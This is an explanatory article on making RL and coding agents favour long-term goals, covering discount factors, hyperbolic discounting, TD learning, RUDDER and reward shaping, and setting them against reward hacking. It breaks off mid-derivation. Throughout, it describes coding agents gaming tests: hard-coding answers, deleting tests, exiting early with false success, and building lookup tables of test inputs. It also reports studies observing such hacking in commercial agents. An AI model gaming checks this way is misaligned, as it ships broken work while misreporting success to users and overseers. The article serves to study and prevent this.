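# Building AI agents that favour long-term goals over short-term rewards, and how shortcuts hijack them

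## What short-term reward-seeking is and how it differs from reward hacking

Short-term reward-seeking means choosing the action that brings the most reward now, even though another would bring more reward, or serve the goal better, later. The term comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error which actions bring it a numerical reward. To make such a system favour later results, engineers can make it look further ahead, credit early steps for the late success they produced, or add a component that overrides the immediate choice. These methods help only if the reward measures the right thing. If it doesn't, the system can get a high reward and still fail at the job, which researchers call reward hacking. The two faults look similar from the outside because the system takes a shortcut in both, but they have different causes, and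 fixing one can leave the other unchanged or make it worse.

### A coding agent and its reward

An agent is anything that chooses actions. A coding agent, for example, is a language model with tools for reading files, editing them and running commands. It might receive the source code of a calendar program and a user's report that the program crashes on 29 February 2024. The state is the current situation, which here includes the code, the report and the output of every command so far. An action is a single move, such as opening a file or changing a line. The policy is the rule that picks an action in each state, and in a coding agent the language model is the policy. The reward is a number the agent receives after an action, often zero until the work is finished.

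*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) describes how developers usually build that reward. They find a bug and its fix in a public repository, restore the code to its state before the fix, and give the agent the bug's description. When the agent finishes, they run hidden tests, which fail on the old code and pass on the repaired code. Passing only approximates a correct fix, but training reinforces anything that passes. The known tricks Gui lists include editing or deleting tests, writing code that recognises a test's inputs, and exiting early with a status that signals success. In the calendar program, one line that returns the right answer only for 29 February 2024 would make the failing test pass but leave the bug in place for 2028.

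The return is the sum of the rewards over a whole run, with each reward multiplied by a discount factor (γ, a number between 0 and 1) for every step of delay. The value function is a learned estimate of the return that will follow from a given state. An agent that has found the cause of the crash but changed nothing yet has earned no reward, but its state has a high value. According to the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), reward measures immediate performance, value measures long-run performance, and an effective agent chooses by value. The reason, Barto explains in *Reinforcement Learning*, is that acting for the largest immediate reward can close off later rewards and reduce the total.

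### Impatience and misdirection

Suppose first that the reward is correct. It gives 1 point for a workaround that prevents the crash for today's users, 3 points for repairing the date arithmetic, and nothing for the one-line trick. The workaround earns its point immediately and closes the ticket, while the repair takes ten more steps. With γ at 0.8, the 3 points are discounted to about 0.3, so the agent ships the workaround. With γ at 0.95, they are discounted to about 1.8, so it does the repair. The first agent is impatient because it gives too little weight to later reward, even though the reward itself is correct.

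If the reward instead pays 1 point for passing the tests, whatever the code does, the trick earns the full reward. This agent is misdirected, and patience doesn't help, because the repair earns no extra reward later. The trick and the repair tie without discounting, and with any discounting the trick wins because it is quicker.

The two faults are independent, so they combine in four ways.

| | The reward matches the goal | The reward is passed tests, and a trick can pass them |
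|---|---|---|
| **Patient agent** | Spends ten more steps on the date arithmetic and repairs it for every year. | Works through a long run on code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. The bug remains. |
| **Impatient agent** | Ships the workaround when the repair is slow. Repairs the bug properly when the repair is a one-character change that pays at once. | Hard-codes the one failing date, or deletes the test, in its first few steps. |

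The lower left cell shows that an impatient agent can behave well when the honest course is also the fastest way to earn reward, as it is with many small bugs. Even under the flawed reward on the right, an impatient agent will fix the bug if the fix takes fewer steps than the trick.

The upper right cell is less intuitive. For example, in *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, from a parser for a simple data format up to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see tests that checked each feature alone, but not a second set that combined the same features, as real use would. The hidden tests required nothing beyond the written specification. One agent, asked for a compiler, went to the trouble of writing 2,900 lines of code built around a lookup table that stored the test inputs.

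Their wider measurement needs more caution. Zhao and colleagues define a "reward hacking gap" as the pass rate on the visible tests minus the pass rate on the hidden ones. They find that its worst cases (the 90th percentile) grow by about 27 percentage points with every tenfold increase in program size, though size explains only about a fifth of the variation. An agent that builds each feature honestly but can't make them work together will also show a gap, which may be part of why weaker models show larger ones. Unlike the lookup table, then, a gap alone is not plain evidence of a hack, because it could result from limited skill.

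Speed is a poor guide to which row an agent belongs in. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, set programming problems in an environment where an agent could easily hard-code the test cases or edit the test files, and saw explicit reward hacking from two commercial coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. Even a perfectly patient agent might give a quick hard-coded answer if passing the tests is all that is ever rewarded. A better check is to make the reward for the honest result arrive sooner. An impatient agent should then switch to the honest course, but this check can't change a misdirected agent's behaviour because there is no such reward to bring forward.

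### What counts as reward hacking

A proxy is a measurable signal, such as passed tests or a satisfaction rating, that stands in for the goal. A shortcut is a course of action that raises the proxy without serving the goal. Reward hacking usually means scoring high on the given reward while failing to achieve what the reward was meant to measure.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, define mathematically when a proxy could lead an agent astray. Their definition covers a proxy reward, a true reward and a set of policies the agent might follow. The pair of rewards is hackable if switching from one policy in the set to another can raise the expected return on the proxy while lowering it on the true reward. Otherwise, the pair is unhackable. Two policies that tie on either reward do not meet this condition, so a test suite that gives full marks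 to both the repair and the trick has not reversed their order. A reversal occurs when an honest attempt that fixes most dates fails the suite while the trick passes it.

Their example is a robot cleaning a three-room house whose owner cares equally about each room. If the robot's reward counts the attic and bedroom but not the kitchen, the reward and the owner's goal form an unhackable pair: the robot may neglect the kitchen, but no increase in its reward makes the house worse overall. If the reward counts only the attic, the pair is hackable, because the robot gets more reward for cleaning just the attic than for cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, which the owner would prefer. It is hard to guess in advance that leaving out a second room would make this difference.

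The main theorem applies when the agent may follow any policy, including random mixtures of actions. In that case, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant and so ranks nothing. This is because expected return is a weighted sum of how often a policy takes each action in each state. Over the full range of policies, two such sums that never rank a pair of policies in opposite orders must produce the same ranking, unless one is constant. But if the agent is limited to a finite set of policies, useful unhackable proxies always exist.

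Anyone who trains an agent on tests has less reason to worry than the theorem suggests at first. Under its definition, a proxy and a true reward are hackable if they rank any two policies in opposite orders, even policies that training would never reach. The definition is also symmetric, so a harmless policy with a low proxy score and a high true one can make the pair hackable. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a dishwashing robot that might solve climate change. They concede that the definition is arguably too strict and that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking".

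*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw et al., 2024) offers a rival, more practical definition. It starts from a base policy, which is how the agent (or a person) behaves before anyone optimises the proxy, and requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward under that policy. An agent optimised for the proxy is reward hacking if it earns less true reward than the base policy did. A coding agent would count as hacking if training on tests left it producing fewer real fixes than before. This is the more useful standard for judging a particular agent, though it doesn't count an agent as hacking if it cheats on some tasks but improves enough on others to earn more true reward overall.

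Current usage is looser than either definition. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), lists reward gaming, specification gaming, reward overoptimisation and reward tampering as synonyms or close relatives of reward hacking. It sorts cases by what the model exploits. The model may inflate surface features that graders like, such as length or flattery; reach an accepted answer through invented reasoning; take advantage of the biases of the judge that scores it; or interfere with its environment, as when a coding agent rewrites the tests. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 accounts from researchers, divides cases more simply, into systems that game a flawed reward and systems that break a limit their developers took for granted. In one of its examples, a household robot rewarded for reducing visible clutter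 might hide things under the table.

Reward tampering, also called wireheading, is changing the process that produces the reward, or the agent's reading of the reward, to obtain more of it. Skalse and colleagues treat it as a special case of reward hacking and acknowledge that the boundary is imprecise. In the calendar program, adding the line that recognises 29 February 2024 is reward hacking but not tampering, because it doesn't change the measuring process. Deleting the test is tampering. Exiting early with a success status falls somewhere between, because the code under test causes the program that counts passes to record a false one.

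The last two terms are controller and capture. A controller is the part of an agent that holds a long-term goal and can override the choice with the highest immediate reward. In the coding agent, it could be a second model that reads each proposed patch and sends the work back if the crash might recur. Capture, or hijacking, means that the controller still plans and persists, but in pursuit of a proxy instead of the goal it was built to serve. If developers had trained the second model to maximise the number of runs that end with every test passing, it might send back a genuine repair that fails one test and accept the lookup table. The agent would look as disciplined as before, and it would belong in the upper right cell of the table.

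### Where the idea of machine self-control comes from

Psychologists studied short-term reward-seeking long before coding agents existed. *Self-control in pigeons under the Mischel paradigm* (Grosch and Neuringer, 1981) describes a procedure that Walter Mischel devised for preschool children. A child could wait for the more preferred of two rewards, or ring a bell to end the wait and get the less preferred one. Grosch and Neuringer ran an analogous test on pigeons, with a key to peck instead of a bell.

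Preference reversal means preferring a larger, later reward from afar but a smaller, sooner one when it is near. Rachlin and Green (1972) demonstrated this in pigeons in *Commitment, choice and self-control*. When offered two seconds of grain at once or four seconds of grain after a four-second delay, the birds invariably took the smaller, immediate reward. The experimenters then let the birds choose in advance between facing that same choice later and having only the large reward available later. The birds kept the choice open when the wait before it was short, but committed themselves to the large reward when the wait was long.

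Ainslie (1974), in *Impulse control in pigeons*, found that some pigeons would act in advance to stop themselves from choosing a small immediate reward. Most of his pigeons pecked for that reward on more than 95% of trials. But three of the ten consistently pecked an earlier key that removed the option, and they left that key alone when it had no such effect. Only three birds did this, so the finding shows what can happen rather than what usually does. Ainslie (1975), in *Specious Reward*, then built a general theory of impulsiveness and impulse control.

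Muraven (2017), in *Designing a Safe Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Agent based on Human Self-Regulation*, later proposed that designers model AI agents on human self-regulation by giving them a hierarchy of goals, having them constantly compare the present state with the desired one, and having them suppress rival goals while pursuing one. He also wanted that suppression to weaken over time, because he thought failures of human self-control are partly useful and keep people from pursuing one thing obsessively. He argues from psychology and reports no experiment on an artificial agent. Berberich and Diepold (2018), in *The Virtuous Machine*, similarly argued for building temperance into machines. They use "moral" to describe how the machine behaves and leave open whether it has true morality.

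Self-control in a machine can be understood functionally too. Calling a coding agent impatient describes its choices, without implying that it feels temptation or exerts willpower. Even for people, inferring an inner cause from a pattern of choices is unreliable, because a discount rate can predict what someone does without being the reason for it. Story, Vlaev and colleagues (2014), in *Does temporal discounting explain unhealthy behavior?*, reviewed 112 studies and found that steep discounting of money is associated with smoking and several other unhealthy habits. But discounting of future health predicted behaviour poorly, and they concluded that cues and habits often trigger actions people had meant to avoid.

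The analogy has another limit, which matters more for engineering. In the pigeon experiments, the larger reward is also the better outcome, because a bird that waits gets more grain and grain is what it wants. The experiments have no equivalent of a test suite that passes broken code, where the agent is rewarded for a bad result. They can suggest ways to make an agent wait for a larger reward, but they can't show whether that reward is worth having.

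## Setting how far ahead the agent looks

An impatient agent with a correct reward needs a longer horizon, and the most direct way to lengthen it is to raise the discount factor γ, which designers usually set before training starts. Setting γ too high makes learning slower and noisier, and the agent may perform worse as a result. The shape of the discount curve also matters, because some shapes lead an agent to make a good plan and then abandon it.

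### The effective horizon

Counting from any moment in a run, the return is

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and so on. At γ = 0 only the next reward counts, and at γ = 1 a late reward counts as much as an early one. The weights 1 + γ + γ² + … add up to 1/(1 − γ), which researchers call the effective horizon. It comes to 20 steps at γ = 0.95 and 100 steps at γ = 0.99. The horizon has no hard edge: at 0.95, a reward 20 steps away keeps about 36% of its value, and one 60 steps away about 5%.

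Suppose the calendar repair takes 20 steps instead of ten and still pays 3 points, while the workaround pays 1 point now. The repair is worth 3γ²⁰ now, so the agent chooses it only if γ exceeds 3^(−1/20), or about 0.947. At 0.94, the repair is worth 0.87 points and the agent chooses the workaround. At 0.95, it is worth 1.08 points and the agent does the repair.

The horizon an agent needs grows in proportion to the delay, while increasing the reward shortens it only slowly. If the repair takes 200 steps, γ must exceed 0.9945, so the agent needs an effective horizon of about 180 steps, up from 19. Tripling the repair's reward to 9 points only halves the horizon required.

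A particular γ is correct when the run has a constant chance of ending at each step. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) shows that discounting by γ is equivalent to not discounting but facing a 1 − γ chance, at every step, that the run ends with no further reward. If the user has a 5% chance of closing the ticket at each step, the right γ is 0.95. Without such a risk, a γ below 1 makes learning easier, but the agent pursues a slightly different goal from the one its designer wants.

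### How a preference reverses

People and animals don't seem to discount by a constant factor. Zarr, Alexander and Brown (2014), in *Discounting of reward sequences*, summarise the evidence that they discount hyperbolically, so that a reward R after a delay D has the value

V = R/(1 + kD)

where k sets how steeply value falls. Exponential discounting, the kind that uses γ, removes the same fraction at every step. Hyperbolic discounting removes a large fraction at first and smaller ones later. With k at 0.5, the first step of delay costs a reward a third of its value, but the step from 20 to 21 costs only about 4%.

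Now let the agent approach both rewards from a distance, with the repair always paying 20 steps after the workaround.

| Steps until the workaround pays | Workaround, hyperbolic (k = 0.5) | Repair, hyperbolic (k = 0.5) | Workaround, exponential (γ = 0.95) | Repair, exponential (γ = 0.95) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| 8 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
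| 0 | 1.00 | 0.27 | 1.00 | 1.08 |

The hyperbolic agent prefers the repair while the workaround is more than 8 steps away, but prefers the workaround once it is nearer. Only the distance to the rewards has changed. An agent that foresaw this switch could commit to the repair while still preferring it, as some of Rachlin and Green's pigeons committed to a larger, later serving of grain.

Hyperbolic discounting doesn't always cause a reversal. For these two rewards the switch comes at 10 − 1/k steps, so at k = 0.1 or below the agent always prefers the repair. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) reports a similar pattern in simulated agents, which stuck to their plans at every steepness tested except 1.8. At 1.8, the agent planned at every step to take the immediate reward once more and then leave for a better one, so it never left.

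Discounting this way can also be reasonable when the agent faces a constant risk of losing the reward but doesn't know how large that risk is. The longer it survives, the more likely it is that the risk was small, so it should discount each extra step of waiting less. Fedus and colleagues repeat a proof by the biologist Peter Sozou that if the possible risks follow an exponential distribution with mean k, the average chance of surviving to time t is exactly 1/(1 + kt). But the calendar repair carries no such unknown risk, and the reversal only loses the agent two points.

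### Why exponential discounting never reverses

In the exponential columns of the table, the repair is always worth 1.08 times as much as the workaround. If the workaround is d steps away, the ratio of the two values is 3γ^(d+20) / γ^d. The d cancels and leaves 3γ²⁰, so getting closer can't change which is worth more. The economist Robert Strotz showed in 1955 that exponential discounting is the only rule with this property among those that weight a reward only by its delay.

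In *Time Consistent Discounting*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) extend the result to agents whose discounting changes with age. They call discounting time-consistent if an agent never revises its plan merely because time has passed. They prove that this holds exactly when the weights an agent uses at a later moment are its original weights for the remaining dates, all multiplied by one constant. Multiplying every weight by the same constant doesn't change which plan is best. If the weights were scaled unequally, there could be two rewards that the agent valued equally under the old weights but not under the new ones. Strotz's result follows for agents whose weights depend only on delay. When such an agent moves forward one step, a reward that was two steps away gets the weight for a one-step delay, and every other future reward's weight shifts in the same way. These shifts must all multiply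 the weights by the same constant, so each weight must be the same fraction of the one before it.

Under the theorem, an agent will also keep to its plan if it counts every reward before a fixed date in full and ignores everything after it. If the window moves with the agent, however, the agent may keep putting its plan off. Lattimore and Hutter describe an agent that counts only the present step and the next one, in a world where the reward for stopping rises towards 1 the longer the agent waits. It plans to stop on the second step for a reward of 2/3, but when it gets there, it sees that waiting one more step would earn slightly more. It therefore keeps waiting forever and never collects a reward. An exponential discounter in the same world stops after a finite wait. Lattimore and Hutter add that game-playing programs often search a fixed number of moves ahead and seldom have this problem,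 presumably because few games have rewards arranged like this.

Reversals also cause problems for the learning method. Standard algorithms estimate the value of one state from the value of the next, which works only if tomorrow's best plan is the rest of today's. Lesmana and Pun (2021), in *A Subgame Perfect Equilibrium Reinforcement Learning Approach to Time-inconsistent Problems*, fix this by working backwards from the final step and treating the agent's future selves as separate players who will each choose by their own preferences. None of those future selves then has a reason to abandon the resulting plan. In the case of the calendar program, though, this doesn't prevent the workaround, because the agent correctly predicts that it will take it when the time comes and plans accordingly.

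Consistency isn't patience either. An exponential discounter with γ at 0.5 prefers the workaround from any distance and never wavers.

### What a higher discount factor costs

Exponential discounting is safe from reversals, but one drawback of setting γ as high as 0.999 is noisier returns. The further ahead an agent counts rewards, the more chance events affect each observed return, so the same action in the same state can produce very different totals. *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) presents discounting as a common way to reduce this variance that also biases the objective.

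Errors also build up when an agent estimates each state's value from the next state's estimate, because mistakes in later estimates carry back to earlier ones. If every step adds an error of 0.01 in the same direction, the total can reach 0.01/(1 − γ), which is 0.2 points at γ = 0.95 and a full point at 0.99, as much as the reward for the workaround. Xu, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning*, warn that early states can be badly misvalued even when the error at each step looks small. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) tested this with γ at 1 on a long task of finite length. An algorithm that looked one step ahead for each update accumulated large value errors, and changing its other settings didn't fix the problem.

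Lowering γ avoids some of this, but *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) points out that it isn't an option when the only reward comes at the end of a long task. With a low γ, that reward would barely influence the agent.

The best setting therefore depends on the task. In *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, Samiei, Precup and Masset (2026) trained agents with ten values of γ on small grid worlds. In a foraging task with 40 scattered rewards, agents collected the most with an effective horizon of 16 steps when the rewards were close together and 32 steps when they were spread out. In a task with one distant goal, agents did well with any horizon from 32 to 512 steps. In another task, which had a large reward that expired, the best horizon was 128 steps.

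Looking somewhat further ahead can even make a choice worse. In one of their examples, the left path pays 10 at once, while the right path pays nothing, then 50, then minus 50. The right path is worth 50γ − 50γ², which beats 10 only when γ lies between about 0.28 and 0.72. A very impatient agent goes left because the 50 is too far off, and a very patient one does so because it also counts the loss. An agent in between goes right because it gives enough weight to the 50 but too little to the loss that follows.

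A designer can also drop γ and have the agent maximise its average reward per step over an endless run. This suits work that never finishes and removes the bias against late rewards, but the agent may still not wait for them, because time spent on one ticket can delay others. If new tickets are always waiting and each workaround takes one step, workarounds earn 1 point per step and repairs earn 3/20, or 0.15, so the agent never repairs anything. If a ticket arrives only every 30 steps, repairs earn 0.1 points per step and workarounds about 0.03, so the agent always chooses repairs.

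### Learning several horizons at once

An agent can learn with many values of γ instead of one. *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations* (Kurth-Nelson and Redish, 2009) models an animal as a set of "micro-agents", each with its own γ and its own value estimates, which vote on what to do. The discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the average weight on a reward D steps away is the integral of γ^D over that range, which equals 1/(1 + D). This is hyperbolic discounting with k = 1.

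A group of time-consistent members can therefore make time-inconsistent choices. With the calendar rewards, the group switches to the workaround at 9 steps. When both rewards are far away, the impatient members value them at almost nothing, so the patient members decide the vote. As the rewards get closer, the impatient members come to value the workaround so highly that they decide the vote instead.

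The separate value estimates are essential because a single learner that applied the hyperbolic formula afresh at every step would multiply by 1/(1 + k) each time, which is very steep exponential discounting. With k at 0.5, the 3-point repair 20 steps away would be worth less than 0.001 points instead of 0.27. Kurth-Nelson and Redish also found that discounting became exponential when their micro-agents shared one set of values.

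Zarr and colleagues tested this model's prediction that people discount each payment separately and add up the results. They asked 25 people to choose between sums now and series of three $1,000 payments later. The prediction generally fitted the answers better than a rival formula in which nearby payments raise one another's value, though the answers were noisy and the choices were hypothetical.

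Fedus and colleagues applied the idea to larger agents, using a neural network that estimates values for many discount factors at once. In a small test world, the agent chose between paths whose rewards rose as 1, 2, 3 and whose lengths rose as 1, 4, 9, with an unknown risk of dying at each step. Combining the estimates hyperbolically gave an average squared error of 0.002, against 0.566 for the best single γ. The gap was this large because the agent's assumption about the risk matched the world exactly. When the true risk followed a different distribution, the errors were 0.235 and 0.266, respectively.

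Fedus and colleagues' hyperbolic agent beat a strong standard agent on 14 of 19 Atari games. They then built a version that learned all the horizons but acted on only one γ, and it did nearly as well. Most of the benefit therefore came from the extra predictions, which seem to help a network learn, rather than from choosing actions hyperbolically. They also capped γ, because learning can become unstable as γ approaches 1.

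Samiei and colleagues use a small network to weight value estimates from different horizons according to the agent's current state. The task changed from foraging to reaching a goal, and then to one with the expiring reward. The agent adapted each time and always learned to collect the expiring reward, which was worth 36 of the last task's 40 points. But in that task the network gave more weight to poor discount factors in five runs, and the agent didn't reliably collect the remaining 4 points. The grids were small enough to store a value for every position, so it's unclear whether the method works for agents that need neural networks throughout.

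### Self-control in a game of capture the flag

Martin and Jhala (2022), in *Dynamic Discounting in Decision-Making*, studied self-control in trained agents directly. Two teams of up to five workers competed for a flag in the centre of a 9×9 map. Bringing the flag home earned 100 points and winning earned another 100, while a loss or a draw after 2,000 steps carried a 100-point penalty. Along the way, attacking an opponent who held the flag earned 1 point and holding the flag earned 0.1.

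Researchers trained agents for 10 million steps with three discount functions and γ starting at 0.95 or 0.99. In some agents γ stayed fixed, in others it rose during training, and in others the agent's confidence in its chosen action replaced it. They also varied the learning rate, which sets how much each update changes the agent.

Agents with "geometric" discounting, meaning the usual γ per step, grabbed the flag 8 times on average and held it for 545 steps. Agents with "exponential" or hyperbolic discounting grabbed it about 3 times and held it for 210 to 251 steps, but returned it far more often. The geometric agents often grabbed the flag and then formed a blockade around the worker holding it. Martin and Jhala call this impulsive and credit the other agents with self-control.

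Their formulas imply the opposite. The "exponential" function weights a reward i steps away by e^(−γi), so with γ at 0.95 or 0.99, a reward keeps only 37% to 39% of its value with each step of delay. This gives an effective horizon of less than two steps, compared with 20 to 100 for the geometric agents. Raising γ makes this agent less patient, the reverse of its usual effect. If the code followed the printed formulas, the agents described as self-controlled looked less far ahead than the ones described as impulsive.

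The problem may lie more in what the reward encouraged than in how far ahead the agents looked. The geometric agents earned a similar average reward to the others but returned fewer flags, while the confidence-based agents earned the lowest average reward and returned the most flags. In this game, a higher reward evidently didn't mean more flags returned.

The learning rate also mattered, as agents whose rate fell by 2% at each update returned about twice as many flags as those on the other two schedules. Martin and Jhala suggest that these agents found a winning approach early and then made changes too small to lose it. All of this rests on thin evidence, though. The spread around the averages is often nearly as large as the averages (8 grabs, give or take 7), return rates appear only in graphs, and the number of runs isn't stated. The study shows that discounting and learning rates can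 change behaviour, but not that a longer horizon produces self-control.

### When the end of the episode is the horizon

Designers who train language models by reinforcement learning commonly set γ to 1, since every episode, or complete run, is finite. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which each action is one token (a word or part of a word) and a single score arrives when the model finishes or reaches a maximum length. With γ at 1, a reward counts the same whenever it arrives within the episode, and nothing after the episode counts. The end of the episode is therefore a fixed deadline of the kind Lattimore and Hutter describe, which can't cause a reversal.

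The maximum episode length then sets how far ahead the agent looks, as γ otherwise would. If an episode allows 15 steps, a 20-step repair earns no reward, so training favours the workaround. If it allows 25, the repair earns its full 3 points. A longer episode also gives an agent more time to pursue a flawed reward.

A popular training method called GRPO scores several attempts at the same task against one another. When designers use it on agents that act over many turns, they often treat the whole interaction as one action. *GEM* (Liu, Sims and colleagues, 2025) explains that this effectively fixes γ at 1 and removes any incentive to finish quickly, so some designers adjust the maximum number of turns instead. Liu and colleagues used a different method, which allows any γ, to train a small language model to guess a number from 1 to 50, with feedback on whether the answer was higher or lower.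 Lower values of γ pushed the model towards the best strategy, which halves the range each time and takes about 5.6 turns. Discounting helped here because the game had no small early reward that could divert the model from finding the answer.

Other researchers apply the discount at each token to make models reason more briefly. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that discounted models matched the accuracy of undiscounted ones with shorter answers. However, for each model and dataset, the comparison used the discounted setting with the shortest answers among those whose accuracy had kept up with the undiscounted model's during training. The result shows that some values of γ can shorten answers without reducing accuracy, but in the same experiments too small a γ could lower accuracy.

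*Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the likely reason: the model may not register the value of a correct answer if the necessary reasoning runs past the effective horizon. Even a γ of 0.999, applied to each token, gives a horizon of only 1,000 tokens, and a correct answer after 5,000 tokens keeps less than 1% of its reward. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports that a model trained with a lower γ on the reward for correct answers switched between approaches more often and quickly gave up on any that didn't seem to lead straight to an answer.

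## Carrying late results back to early actions

An agent can give full weight to a late reward and still not have learned how to earn it. If the calendar repair earns 3 points after 20 steps, the agent has to learn which of those steps mattered. It may have needed to search the date code but not to open the licence file, yet both steps came before the same reward. This is the credit assignment problem. Algorithms tackle it by passing value backwards from the reward to earlier states. Designers can also add rewards for progress along the way, or wait for an action's consequences before scoring it.

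### Temporal-difference learning

The standard method, temporal-difference (TD) learning, corrects the value of each state using the value of the state that follows. When the agent moves from state s to state s′ and receives a reward r, it makes the update

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

where V(s) is its current estimate for s, and α is the learning rate. The part in brackets is the TD error: what the agent expects after taking the step, minus what it expected before.

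Suppose the repair has only four states. In A the agent has read the report, in B it has found the cause, in C it has rewritten the date arithmetic, and in D it has checked the new code. Leaving D closes the ticket and pays 3 points, and the other moves pay nothing. With γ at 1, α at 0.5 and every estimate starting at 0, repeated runs give these values:

| After run | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
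| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.38 | 1.50 | 2.63 |
| 4 | 0.19 | 0.94 | 2.06 | 2.81 |
| 10 | 2.48 | 2.84 | 2.97 | 3.00 |

In run 1, D rises from 0 to 1.5, halfway to 3. The other states stay at 0 because each leads to a state still worth 0. In run 2, C rises to 0.75 because it leads to D, which is now worth 1.5. The effect of the reward moves back one state per run and reaches A in run 4.

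Suppose the agent can instead take the workaround at A for an immediate 1 point. This agent doesn't discount, so it should prefer the repair. But after four complete repairs it still values B at only 0.94, so it would take the workaround if it followed its estimates. After a fifth repair it values B at 1.5 and would choose the repair. An agent that never tried options that looked worse would never make those five repairs, so it would keep acting impatiently even with a γ of 1.

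Longer tasks make this slower. With 20 states, the first state's value doesn't change until run 20 and gets halfway to its true value in run 39. The delay is far worse if the agent treats each value as a plain average of everything it has seen, using a learning rate of 1 in the first run, 1/2 in the second, 1/3 in the third and so on. The zeros from early runs then hold the average down. With four states, the first state's value gets halfway after 21 runs, but with 20 states it takes more than 100 million. Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues prove in *RUDDER* (2018) that the number of updates TD learning needs can grow exponentially with the delay.

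### Eligibility traces

Monte Carlo learning avoids the slow relay by waiting until the run ends, then moving every state's value towards the total reward that followed it. In the four-state chain, all four values would rise to 1.5 after one run. The drawback is noise, because each total includes every later reward, including those the earlier action did not affect.

Eligibility traces are a compromise between TD learning and Monte Carlo learning. The agent keeps a number, called a trace, for each state. It sets the trace to 1 when it visits the state and multiplies it by γλ at every later step, where λ is a setting between 0 and 1. Each TD error then updates every state's value in proportion to its trace. With λ at 0.9, the 3-point reward in the first run raises the value of D by 1.5, C by 1.35, B by 1.22 and A by 1.09. Setting λ to 0 gives ordinary TD learning, and setting it to 1 gives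 Monte Carlo learning.

Traces assign credit by how recent a step was, regardless of what it contributed. If the agent opens the licence file just before the ticket closes, that step gets more credit than finding the cause did. The mistake will eventually be corrected over many runs, since the agent will also succeed without opening the file. Traces also fade over long delays, so at λ = 0.9, a state visited 200 steps before the reward receives less than a billionth of the update.

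### Moving the reward to the step that earned it

RUDDER, a method from Arjona-Medina and colleagues, tries to identify the steps that affected the final reward. It trains an LSTM (a neural network with a memory for sequences) to predict a run's total reward after each step. Each step then receives the change in that prediction as its reward. Suppose the network predicts 0.6 points after the agent reads the report, 0.6 after it opens the licence file, 2.1 after it finds the cause and 3 after the repair. The four steps receive 0.6, 0, 1.5 and 0.9.

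These rewards add up to the original 3. When the network's predictions are wrong, RUDDER adds a correction at the end, so every run keeps its original total and the best policy stays the same. If the redistribution is perfect, the expected future reward is zero at every step. The agent can then judge an action by averaging the reward right after it, without passing value estimates back from state to state.

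The last state often reveals the result by itself. A network that receives the finished repair as input could predict 3 points from that alone and give the earlier steps no credit. RUDDER counters this by giving the network the differences between successive states instead of the states themselves.

One of the tests closely matches the choice between a repair and a workaround. A bomb sits on a 31×31 grid, and an agent that reaches it has a 50% chance of earning 1,000 points when the episode ends. Each move towards the bomb brings a small penalty, and each move away brings a small reward. Running away at once therefore earns points immediately, but fewer on average than going to the bomb first. RUDDER learned the better policy faster than Monte Carlo learning, TD learning with traces and a tree-search method at every delay tested, and its lead over TD learning grew exponentially with the delay.

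Arjona-Medina and colleagues designed this task and two others to expose the weaknesses of rival methods, so a large advantage there is unsurprising. The gain was smaller across 52 Atari games, where RUDDER learned faster than a standard algorithm on 32 and finished with a higher score on 29. It did better on four games the team chose for their long delays. They warn that RUDDER struggles with very long sequences and can create spurious rewards. Some later methods are simpler. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes one that divides the final return equally among all the steps.

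Better credit assignment can correct an agent's preference for short-term rewards when the agent hasn't yet learned what its early steps are worth. It won't help if the agent is rewarded for the wrong thing. For example, if the final reward is for passing tests, RUDDER will credit the step in which the agent wrote a lookup table of the expected answers.

### Rewarding progress

Reward shaping adds intermediate rewards to guide learning towards a distant one. It can speed up learning greatly, but it also changes what the agent is trying to maximise.

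In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) quotes a passage from their paper reporting that the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. It earned reward during the part of each lap when it faced the goal and lost none during the rest.

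Klassen reduces the problem to a row of four positions leading to a goal worth 100 points. Each move along the row costs 1 point, but the designer adds 3 for every move forwards, so a step forward earns 2 points and a step back costs 1. Going back and forth therefore gains a point each time. Without discounting, an agent can collect more this way than by reaching the goal. A coding agent could do the same if it earned a point whenever a failing test began to pass, because it could break the code and fix it repeatedly.

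The slides explain a paper of the same name by Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), which gives a safe form of shaping. The designer assigns each state a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might estimate how close the state is to the goal. The added reward for moving from s to s′ is

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

To see why this is safe, add up the extra rewards over a run through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on to a final state s_T, discounting each one as usual:

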